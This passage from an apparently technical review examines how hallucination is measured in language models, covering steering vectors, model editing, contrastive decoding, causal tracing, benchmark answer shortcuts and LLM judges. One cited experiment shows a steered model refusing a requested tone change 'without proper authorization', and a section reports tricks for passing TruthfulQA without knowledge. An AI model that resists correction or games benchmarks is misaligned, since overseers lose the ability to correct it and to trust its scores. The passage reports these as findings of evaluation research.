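In the original model, both measures moved in the intended direction, but by different amounts. Steering away from hallucination lowered the letter's probability by 0.42, while steering towards it raised the probability by only 0.09, partly because a probability of 0.81 has little room to rise. The ratings changed by similar amounts, 0.68 and 0.56 respectively.

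Fine-tuning moved the two measures in opposite directions. Training on accurate letters cut the probability of the hallucinated letter from 0.81 to 0.32, a larger reduction than steering achieved, but the GPT-4 rating rose from 3.28 to 3.96. Judged by the letters alone, the model had improved greatly, even though its open answers had, if anything, become less accurate. Steering the fine-tuned model then changed the ratings but left the letter probabilities almost unchanged.

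The average ratings are imprecise because each covers only 50 answers. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 3 points, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4, and the rise from 3.28 to 3.96 could be chance. The effect of steering is more convincing because the average rating moved in the expected direction at all six steps in the table, although every step used the same 50 questions.

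The GPT-4 rating can fall because fewer answers are false or because the false ones are less extreme, so it is also not a hallucination rate. Many of the questions test whether the model accepts a false premise, and few resemble a request for a birthday. One question asked about the filling of Mexican tacos made from the pages of old books. The model listed shredded meat and spices when steered strongly towards hallucination, and rejected the premise when steered away from it.

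A vector that makes a model quicker to reject premises may not improve its knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU questions reduced to two options. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the correct option from 0.63 to 0.57, a loss of truthfulness by the pairwise measure. Subtracting five of the six vectors for other behaviours had a similar effect, so the loss may come from a general disturbance of the model.

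The probabilities of the answer letters and the ratings of the open answers differed most clearly for refusal. Steering the smaller model raised the probability of the refusing option from 0.42 at λ = −1 to 0.89 at λ = +1, but GPT-4's rating of how much the open answers refused stayed between 4.60 and 4.62.

### Averages and individual questions

A probability can't exceed one, so steering seems to lose its effect as the probability gets close to that limit. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, avoided this by using the difference between the two letters' logits:

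m(λ) = z(letter of the target behaviour) − z(letter of the opposite)

The measure m is the log-probability of the option letter for the target behaviour minus that of the other letter. When the target behaviour is hallucination, a positive m means the model favours the false answer. Tan and colleagues calculated m at seven values of the multiplier λ from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope steerability. With a slope of 1, raising λ from −1 to +1 increases m by 2, which multiplies the odds of the target letter by about 7.4.

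One study tested steering vectors on 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Steerability varied widely between questions on the same topic. For several datasets, the vector moved the log-probability gap in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. The average gap can still improve when this happens.

The effect also depended on whether the target option was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the data used to compute the vector. Free-form answers have no option letters, so any part of the effect that comes from the labels cannot carry over to them.

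Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering is unreliable, using 36 datasets with two options per question. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer lay far apart along the steering vector. A researcher can check both before using a vector. But because these datasets also test a choice between two options, the checks predict whether steering shifts that choice consistently and may not predict whether it improves free-form replies.

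Braun suspects that a straight line is too simple for many behaviours. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, share this suspicion and move the activations along a curve instead. In two small open models, they measure safety-related behaviours such as seeking power by the probability of the option that shows the behaviour. For emotional traits such as enthusiasm, they have a judge score open text. The curved method beat straight-line steering across several behaviours by the first measure and for many traits by the second. This agreement can't show that a larger shift in probability on a given behaviour produces a larger shift in the text, because the two measures cover different behaviours. Power-seeking and enthusiasm are also very different from factual error.

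### Scoring whole answers after steering

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example of steering that worked in multiple choice but failed in open text. They instructed Llama 2 7B Chat never to let its user change it, then steered it towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from people. When asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone, the steered model chose "Yes" if the prompt listed the options. Without the options, but with the same steering vector, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

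The example is one question about corrigibility, with one sampled reply per format. It shows that multiple-choice success can fail to carry over to another format, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens, least of all for hallucination.

Pres and colleagues also describe a case in which steering changed the model but the generated text didn't show it. They steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and had it complete a sentence about getting a new car now or a better one in a year. The reply contained "latter option", so the steering seemed to have failed. But the model had given "latter" and "immediate" a probability of 0.39 each, and "immediate", "shorter" and "short" a combined 0.55, so another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. The probabilities showed this at once, though grading 20 sampled replies would have shown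 it too.

To combine open questions with probabilities, Pres and colleagues took 50 open prompts and had GPT-4 write a desirable and an undesirable continuation for each. For hallucination, these are a true and a false answer in ordinary sentences. They computed the log-likelihood of every continuation with and without steering and rescaled the values so that they could compare the two models. They report two scores:

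- the average rise in the log-likelihood of the true continuations
- the average fall in the log-likelihood of the false continuations

Both scores are positive if the intervention works as intended. Pres and colleagues calculate them on the true continuations to which the unsteered model gives the lowest probability and the false ones to which it gives the highest, because these are where it most needs improvement. With 50 prompts, the top 25% contains about 12 of each.

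They compared steering against hallucination with inference-time intervention. This method uses simple classifiers to find the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) whose activations best separate true from false answers, and then shifts those activations in the truthful direction. Each cell gives the rise for true continuations, then the fall for false ones:

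| Intervention | Top 25% | Top 50% | Top 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Contrastive activation addition against hallucination | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.07 | 0.01, 0.06 |

The sum of the two scores is the change in the difference between the average true and the average false continuation. In the top 25%, this sum is 0.16 for inference-time intervention and 0.07 for contrastive activation addition. The sum doesn't distinguish making true continuations more likely from making false ones less likely. In the top 50%, contrastive activation addition made false continuations less likely but hardly raised the true ones, so most of the probability it freed went to unscored text.

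Steering towards myopia gave scores of −0.02 and 0.05 in the top 25%. The difference between the two groups grew by 0.03, even though the model became less likely to write either. Reporting the scores separately therefore solves part of the problem that pair mass solves for short answers.

The scores are still likelihoods of text that GPT-4 wrote, so they don't cover other falsehoods that Llama 2 might write. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's wording may be unusual for Llama 2, but they consider this less critical because they compare the same text before and after steering. That comparison removes a constant penalty for unfamiliar wording, but a sentence may become twice as likely and still be one that the model almost never writes.

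Choosing the hardest continuations may also make an intervention look more effective than it is. If steering only pulled all the likelihoods closer together, the lowest likelihoods among the true continuations would rise and the highest among the false ones would fall, even if the model had become no more sensitive to the truth. The results are good evidence that inference-time intervention moved these likelihoods further than contrastive activation addition did, but they don't include the rate of false statements under either method.

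Even two measures based on likelihood can disagree about steering. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, would also make a model less truthful. Adding the vector lowered Llama 2 7B Chat's average probability for the correct option by 0.05 on TruthfulQA questions with two lettered options. Pres and colleagues measured the likelihood of their own true and false continuations and found that the same kind of steering had virtually no effect.

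### Editing a single fact

Model editing aims to change one fact in a model's weights and leave everything else as it was. An editor might teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. A simple test of success asks whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one:

log p(new answer) − log p(old answer) > 0

This is the log-probability gap with the new answer in place of the true one, and it also leaves out every other answer the model might give.

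Evaluators use the same comparison in reverse to check facts that an edit should not have changed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the example of an edit that moves Watts Humphrey from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The evaluator then asks where Mike, who also works in Illinois, works and checks that the Illinois institute is still more probable than the Massachusetts one. Liu and colleagues consider this test too lenient because it detects damage only if Mike moves to that one alternative, so an edited model that placed him at Stanford could still pass.

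Another common test of editing uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the preceding tokens of the target answer at each step, and counts how many of the target's tokens the model ranks first. Suppose the target answer to a question about Grete Stern's husband is "Horacio Coppola". An edited model would begin its own reply with "Juan", but ranks "Coppola" first once it is given "Horacio". If each name is one token, the model scores 50%, even though its own reply would be wrong.

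A summed log-probability is stricter than this count because it includes the low probability of "Horacio". We therefore can't infer from the failures of token matching how wrong the log-probability gap would be, but they are examples of what can happen when an evaluator scores a prescribed answer and never lets the model write one.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the difference. They collected 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets and applied each editing method to the questions that a model had answered wrongly. In the conventional test, they used teacher forcing and counted matching tokens. In the realistic one, they put instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped and had an LLM judge compare the reply with the target answer. Average success fell from about 96% to 38.5% on Llama 2 7B Chat:

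| Method | How it changes the model | Teacher-forced token match | Free generation with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| WISE | Added memory | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | Added memory | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| ROME | Rewriting weights at a chosen place | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEND | A second network that predicts the weight changes | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| MEMIT | Rewriting weights at chosen places | 92.9% | 55.2% |

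The two tests also rank the methods differently. WISE and GRACE score higher than ROME on token match but far lower in free generation. The choice of questions explains little of the difference between the tests, because scores on two older editing benchmarks also fell sharply when Yang and colleagues switched to free generation.

An experiment on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 of the questions and five of the methods, changed one part of the conventional test at a time to find out which part inflated the results. With instructions in the prompt, replacing teacher forcing with the model's own earlier tokens lowered the scores by 8 to 38 percentage points. The conventional test also cuts the reply at the length of the target answer. Letting the model continue to a natural stop lowered the scores of four methods by another 17 to 38 points, while the fifth, GRACE, was already close to zero. For the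 other four, cutting the reply had hidden more failures than teacher forcing had.

The edited models often gave the right answer and then followed it with false or repetitive text. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Another answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics correctly and then wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name repeatedly. The repetition is useless to a reader but not false, so the failure rate in this experiment is higher than the hallucination rate. The log-probability gap would also miss text that follows the right answer.

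Editing one fact at a time is the easiest case. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success in free generation fell to about 10%. After the same number of edits on Llama 2, WISE scored 80.2% by token match but only 19.5% when the model wrote freely.

Liu and colleagues examined what teacher forcing measures in an unedited model. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct 2,000 factual questions, and a small OpenAI model judged that about 33% of its replies agreed with the reference answers. On those questions, Llama ranked 40.6% of the reference tokens first under teacher forcing, compared with 37.6% on the questions where its reply disagreed with the reference. The token match thus barely distinguished facts that the model could state from facts that it could not. Teacher forcing gives the model the preceding reference tokens, and after "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation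 whatever the question was.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the full next-token distribution at the end of the question before and after an edit. This would detect a shift to Stanford as well as to Massachusetts. But it measures only how much the model has changed, not whether the change is an improvement or a new error.

### Decoding methods

A change in decoding can reduce false statements without changing the model's log-probabilities. Sampling at temperature 1 and greedy decoding use the same distribution for a given text, so the log-probability gap computed from that distribution is the same for both. But the accuracy of the replies can differ considerably.

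Contrastive decoding goes further and alters the logits before it chooses a token. The original version ran a weaker language model beside the main one and penalised tokens that only the weaker one favoured. In models that read both images and text, the comparison usually comes from the same model with a damaged input. Visual contrastive decoding, for example, adds noise to the image, on the theory that a model that can't see properly will fall back on its habits and hallucinate. With z for the ordinary logit of a token and z* for its logit with the damaged input, the usual setting gives

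z_new = 2z − z* = z + (z − z*)

A token becomes more likely if the model gives it a higher probability with the clear image than with the noisy one. If the theory is right, the model should then mention fewer objects that aren't in the image.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested the theory with both yes-or-no questions and free captions. The yes-or-no questions come from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in an image. They measured the margin

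m = z(Yes) − z(No)

The log-probability gap between the true and the false answer is m when the object is present and −m when it is absent. To reduce hallucination, a method has to lower m on the questions where the model wrongly says "Yes" without changing it where "Yes" is correct.

In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model, visual contrastive decoding raised the margin in favor of "Yes" by an average of 3.60 on 3,453 correct "Yes" answers and by 3.32 on 257 hallucinated ones. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "Yes". Bendre and colleagues also found that the margin rose less for a randomly chosen hallucination than for a randomly chosen correct answer 52.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

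Two other contrastive methods did somewhat better, at 63.9% and 69.1%, but neither made a useful correction. Self-introspective decoding, which keeps only the least informative parts of the image for its comparison, also raised the margin on hallucinated answers, though by less than on correct ones. Instruction contrastive decoding, which puts a misleading instruction in the prompt, lowered the margin on hallucinations by an average of 0.17, far too little to change most answers when the typical margin was about 3.

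A shift that ignores the image can still improve a benchmark score. Suppose a method adds the same constant c to every margin, and half of the objects are present. The gap improves by c on half of the questions and worsens by c on the other half, so the average gap doesn't change. But pairwise accuracy can rise if the model previously favored one answer too much. Bendre and colleagues found that the best constant raised accuracy from 85.49% to 86.86%, more than any of the three contrastive methods did.

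For free text, they had three models describe 500 images and scored the captions with CHAIR, which looks for the names of objects that are not in the image. CHAIR uses a fixed list of 80 kinds of object and their synonyms instead of an LLM judge, so it misses everything outside the list. The table gives the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object:

| Decoding method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
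|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling without unlikely tokens | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

To prevent nonsense, the contrastive methods exclude every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one. The row for sampling without unlikely tokens shows the effect of this step alone, without the damaged image. The step makes sampling more similar to greedy decoding, which leaves the log-probability gap unchanged and produced the fewest hallucinated objects in captions for all three models.

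Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive adjustment with random noise of a similar size. With noise, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding. For self-introspective decoding, noise did about as well as the real adjustment. If random noise works as well as a method, the method's effect can't depend on what it has learned about the image.

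The yes-or-no questions and the captions therefore support the same conclusion about contrastive decoding, but for different reasons. A shift in the threshold between "Yes" and "No" can produce a gain on the questions, while less random sampling can produce one on the captions, so a gain on one is no reason to expect a gain on the other. The margin analysis covers only one model, and all three models are fairly small, so the conclusion may not hold for larger ones.

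### Causal tracing

Researchers also use the gap to find the parts of a model that matter for a fact. In a typical causal tracing experiment, they run the model on a question and save its activations. They run it again with noise added to the name in the question, so that the model loses track of who or what the question is about. In a third run, they keep the noise but restore one saved activation. The effect of that component on the gap D is

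effect = D(with the component restored) − D(with noise only)

Liu and colleagues explain that several editing methods use such experiments to choose which token and layer to change. The decisive token is often the last one in the subject's name.

A large effect means that the component carries information that separates the true answer from the chosen false one, but not necessarily that it causes the model to write falsehoods. Suppose that restoring a component raises "Darwin" from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers "Wallace" from 0.10 to 0.05, while "Huxley" stays at 0.60. The gap moves from −0.69 to +0.69, but greedy decoding writes "Huxley" in both runs. The pair mass is 0.15 each time, so a reversed gap doesn't guarantee that the text changes, even when the pair mass is constant.

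The component may also have much the same effect on every question. The contrastive adjustment in LLaVA multiplied the odds of "Yes" by about 28 on the average hallucination and by about 37 on the average correct answer. Someone who traced only the hallucinated answers would have seen a very large effect on the gap and might have concluded that they had found the source of the error. Only the comparison with correct answers showed that the effect was unrelated to the error.

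Causal tracing usually begins with a question the model can answer, because the experiment needs a correct answer to restore. It therefore identifies components that help the model recall a fact. A hallucination about a fact the model never learned may have a different cause, such as a tendency to produce common names, and the noise added in causal tracing may not imitate a missing fact well.

The editing methods ROME and MEMIT rewrite weights at places found by tracing. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, they corrected between 55% and 69% of wrong answers on the new questions in free generation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that changes at those places can control what a model writes. But a strong enough change can override an error that arose somewhere else, so the corrections do not show where the errors arose.

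To show that a component causes hallucinated text, an experimenter would need questions to which the model gives false free-form answers. They would then alter the component while the model writes and have a judge grade the complete replies, counting abstentions separately from correct answers. They would also need to test a random change of the same size as a control, because noise alone reduced hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions.

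## How reliable the answer pairs and the judges are

The log-probability gap depends on the answers an evaluator writes, and the hallucination rate depends on the judge. A flaw in the answers or the judge can be mistaken for a property of the tested model. Researchers have checked answer pairs by testing whether a classifier can pick out the true answers without seeing the questions, and they have checked judges by having people regrade the same replies.

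### TruthfulQA's multiple-choice options

Many studies take their true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The paper that introduced it, *TruthfulQA* (2021), found that the largest models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned more of the falsehoods in their training texts. The test was designed for models to answer in their own words. A version of GPT-3 trained to grade these answers agreed with people on 90% to 96% of those from models outside its training data. To help with grading, the test also lists several wordings of many true and false answers.

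These lists became a multiple-choice test with one true answer and usually four or five false ones. Its creators scored it with log-probabilities and did not show models the options. Later evaluators often included all the options in the prompt, which let a model compare them. For example, one question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and the options include both smoking weed and smoking marijuana. Both must be wrong, because they mean the same thing and only one option can be right.

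In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) tested such tricks on 256 of the questions. Always choosing the odd one out was right 73% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. Adding the rule about equivalent options could in theory raise this to almost 80%. A program that used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply both tricks without seeing the questions got about two thirds right.

In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replaced TruthfulQA's answer options. The version announced in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* has one true and one false answer per question, so there is no odd one out. They hand-picked false answers that express the misconception and, where possible, match the true answer in length and format.

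Evans and colleagues doubt that the tricks distorted earlier results much, because models scored similarly on both versions and nearly all did better on the new one. This is good evidence that models didn't use the odd-one-out trick on every question they couldn't answer, since a model that did should have done better on the old version. But it doesn't rule out occasional use. The new version has two options, so guessing is right 50% of the time. A model that used the trick only occasionally, raising its success on the questions it couldn't answer from 22% to 40% on the old version, would still have done better on the new one.

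### Finding the true answer without the question

The new pairs also contain a shortcut. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on half of the pairs to choose the true answer without seeing the question. It chose correctly on 83% of the other half.

The same procedure reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may make them easier to tell apart from the others. Removing shortcuts is hard. GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, lowered the accuracy of models that were only prompted with the options, but the fine-tuned classifier scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

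However, the answers can reveal the subject even when the question is hidden. If one answer says that a song is about marijuana and the other says it is about the loss of childhood innocence, a model can guess the question and use information about the song from its training. The 83% therefore probably reflects some knowledge as well as differences in style.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, removed nearly all use of knowledge from the test. They reduced each answer to six numbers that describe its style:

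- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

A simple statistical classifier used these numbers to label 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly as true or false, though it judged each answer separately and couldn't compare the two in a pair. The count of negations mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

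This pattern is partly reasonable, because the right response to a misconception is often "No". But a benchmark with this pattern can't easily distinguish a model that knows why a belief is false from one that tends to contradict whatever a question suggests.

Other hallucination tests have larger flaws. Namjoo and colleagues measured the problem by the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.715 for TruthfulQA, 0.821 for MedHallu, a medical test, and 0.973 for the question-answering part of HaluEval. The hallucinated answers in HaluEval average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a classifier can identify most of the hallucinated answers by length alone.

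To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that contributed most to the pattern, then restored any pairs they could without exceeding their limit. This left 476 of 790 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. The rankings of 14 open models on the cleaned and full sets correlated at 0.915. Some agreement was inevitable because the cleaned pairs make up 60% of the full set, but the result suggests that stylistic cues had not determined most of the ranking.

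### What the shortcuts mean for cloze scoring

Cloze scoring prevents some of these shortcuts because the model never sees the candidate answers side by side. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four models the options from three multiple-choice datasets without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. *Artifacts or Abduction* considers two ways the options could help. A model may compare them with each other, or it may prefer certain kinds of option, such as those that contain the word "always", regardless of the others. A preference for certain wordings still affects the probabilities in cloze scoring.

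The classifier that reached 83% had also trained on hundreds of labelled pairs. A model under cloze scoring usually has no such training, so it won't necessarily favour the style of the true answers. It could even favour the style of the false ones, for example if it rarely starts an answer with "No". The 83% is therefore evidence that the true and false answers differ, but it does not show whether cloze scores are too high, or by how much.

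Length is a more direct problem, because summed scores penalise longer answers. If each extra word in HaluEval's answers lowered the log-probability by just 1, the average gap would favour the true answers by 8.9, even for a model that had learned none of the facts. Averaging per token could instead favour the long false answers.

Style can also make an intervention look better than it is. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-probability of every answer that opens with a negation and leaves other answers unchanged. On TruthfulQA, the average log-probability gap would rise by 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19 without any improvement in the model's factual knowledge. This is a realistic risk, since the hallucination vector described earlier seemed to change how readily Llama 2 rejected a false premise. An evaluator could check for it by calculating the change separately for pairs where neither answer opens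 with a negation.

Training a classifier on flawed pairs is riskier than using them for cloze scoring, because the classifier can learn the style of the answers. Namjoo and colleagues tested this with 131 questions on which the false answers had the negations, hedging and extra length. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B was right 26.7% of the time after training on the full TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the cleaned version. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing, so cleaning helped but did not make this classifier reliable. A probe or steering vector built from the same pairs might also respond to negation instead of truth.

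### Checking graders against people

Before LLM judges became common, many researchers graded short answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. A common version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. But a correct answer in a long sentence may score low because most of its words aren't in the reference, and a wrong answer may score high because it differs from the reference in only one important word.

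Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE-L and an LLM judge with human graders. The judge was GPT-4o mini. Three people graded 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to questions from Google searches. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Everyone counted refusals as hallucinations:

| | LLM judge | ROUGE-L |
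|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers that people also considered hallucinations | 73.6% | 40.1% |
| Hallucinations found | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Agreement with people | 0.72 | 0.14 |

The agreement scores appear to be corrected for chance. Together with the other figures, they imply that the judge agreed with people on about 86% of the answers, and ROUGE did on about 48%. ROUGE missed few hallucinations but flagged many correct answers as hallucinations. About a quarter of the judge's hallucination verdicts were also wrong, so the judge would have considerably overstated the hallucination rate in this sample. Both graders would probably do better on a random sample, which would contain fewer disputed answers.

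For *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), four people graded each of 450 answers. A prompted LLM judge agreed with the individual graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.85, almost as high as the 0.83 to 0.86 among the graders. ROUGE-L had a kappa of about 0.2 when answers needed a ROUGE-L score of 0.3 to count as correct, and zero when they needed 0.5, a threshold that several published studies have used.

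Santilli and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and the verdicts of LLM judges, which are often suspected of favouring longer answers. ROUGE-L clearly favoured short answers, with correlations of −0.5 to −0.7 between score and length. However, these judges had reference answers and graded responses to short factual questions. A judge may still favour length when it compares two essays without a reference.

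### Judges that share the model's false beliefs

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on what it has learned, and it may have learned the same falsehoods as the model it grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

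Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where possible, model design. Using a strong judge from another company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. This usually overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. For example, suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly and the tested model answers 60% correctly, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The judge would then accept 72% of the model's answers, the 60% that are correct plus the 12% that match its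 own wrong answers. A perfect model would score only 80%, because the judge would reject its correct answers to the questions the judge got wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 and estimated that they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for the average of n equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

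effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At this correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8, independent judges. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only when the shared errors were ignored. They recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of examples with trusted labels before choosing how to combine the judges' votes.

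When measuring hallucination, the most harmful error for judges to share is accepting a false statement, because their agreement then looks like confirmation. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel of judges working without references is likely to miss the same false claims, then checks risky "accept" decisions against evidence.

### How much references and training help

Reference answers help a great deal. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, they raised DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the correct grades from 0.72 to 0.98.

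The judge has to follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by swapping references so that they conflicted with what the judge had learned. Across four datasets, even strong judges often failed to grade by the reference they were given. Correct references rarely conflict with what the judge has learned, but when they do, the judge and the model may share a false belief. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on average across ordinary questions and still accept a popular misconception.

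Newer models do not automatically solve the problem. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, tested several judges with a prompt alone and then trained a small one. The figures are macro-F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and give both verdicts equal weight:

| Judge | Hallucination | Correctness |
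|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, not trained for judging | 88.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for judging | 99.6% | 97.7% |

For each training answer, Zangooei and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 write a similar answer that should receive the opposite verdict. The small judge improved a great deal, but the test data came from six datasets that include HaluEval and TruthfulQA. Both have stylistic patterns, so the judge may have learned some of the style of false answers during training. The contrasting answers should reduce this risk because they keep length and style the same, but the original answers remained in the training data. Testing the judge on new replies from several models would be a fair check.

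Evaluators can also estimate how often a judge accepts false answers and rejects true ones, then correct the measured hallucination rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into its estimates and notes that most evaluations treat the judge's verdicts as correct or make only rough adjustments.

### How judge errors affect tests of confidence scores

Researchers test a confidence score by checking whether it assigns lower confidence to wrong answers. They usually get the labels "right" and "wrong" from a judge or from ROUGE, so a labelling error counts against the score, or sometimes in its favour. The usual measure is again the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one.

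If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score, they make every score look worse than it is. For a true AUC of A, the measured value is

measured AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (A − 0.5)

where a is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and b the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.74. The best score still comes out on top on average, because all of them shrink towards 0.5 by the same factor.

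Santilli and colleagues prove that the ranking can become biased when the labels and the score share a bias. For example, take 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, half of each long and half short. A detector that flags every long answer as wrong would be useless, with an AUC of 0.5. If ROUGE mislabels 30 of the 50 long correct answers as wrong, the detector's measured AUC rises to 0.66, even though length still doesn't predict whether an answer is correct.

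The summed log-probability of a model's own answer shares ROUGE's bias against long answers. Santilli and colleagues compared eight methods across four models and four datasets, and the ranking depended on how the answers were labelled. Counting tokens or characters was competitive when the labels came from ROUGE and similar measures but ranked last when LLM judges supplied them.

Changing the labels also caused the large drops in *The Illusion of Progress*. For Mistral's answers to the Google questions, the AUC of perplexity, a version of the average log-probability score described earlier, fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's. Janiak and colleagues report a drop of 45.9% because they divide by the lower number, but relative to the original value the drop is 31%. The advantage over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

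This drop was the largest and is not typical. Averaged over three datasets, perplexity's AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.570 for Mistral but rose from 0.715 to 0.725 for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. It was more stable, with its average AUC falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama. Adding five example answers to the prompt generally made the two kinds of label agree better, perhaps because the models wrote answers in the same format as the references.

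Janiak and colleagues also found that the mean and standard deviation of answer length could match or beat methods such as semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with the study by Santilli and colleagues, in which length ranked last. Part of the difference may come from how length was measured, since variation in length across several samples can reflect uncertainty that the length of a single answer does not. A new confidence score should outperform word count before anyone credits it with detecting falsehoods.

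Studies also treat abstentions differently. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and excluded abstentions, while Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. A score that assigns low confidence to refusals would benefit from counting them as hallucinations but not from excluding them. The methods' performance in *OpenHalDet* varied with the task and the model. GPT-4o mini labeled the answers in all 17 datasets, so any consistent bias in its verdicts could affect them all.

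### Confident falsehoods

Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, tested a particularly cheap confidence score. They take the first token of the answer itself, skipping openers such as "Answer:", and compute

confidence = 1 − H / log 100

where H is the entropy of the 100 most probable tokens at that position. The result is zero if the probability is spread evenly over them and one if a single token has all of it.

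Gabriel and Wang tested this score on 2,000 factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for a method that samples ten more answers and checks how many agree in meaning. The advantage was statistically significant in only three of six tests, but the score needs just one answer. The judge was a larger version of one of the tested models, Qwen2.5, and they acknowledge it may have favoured that model's answers.

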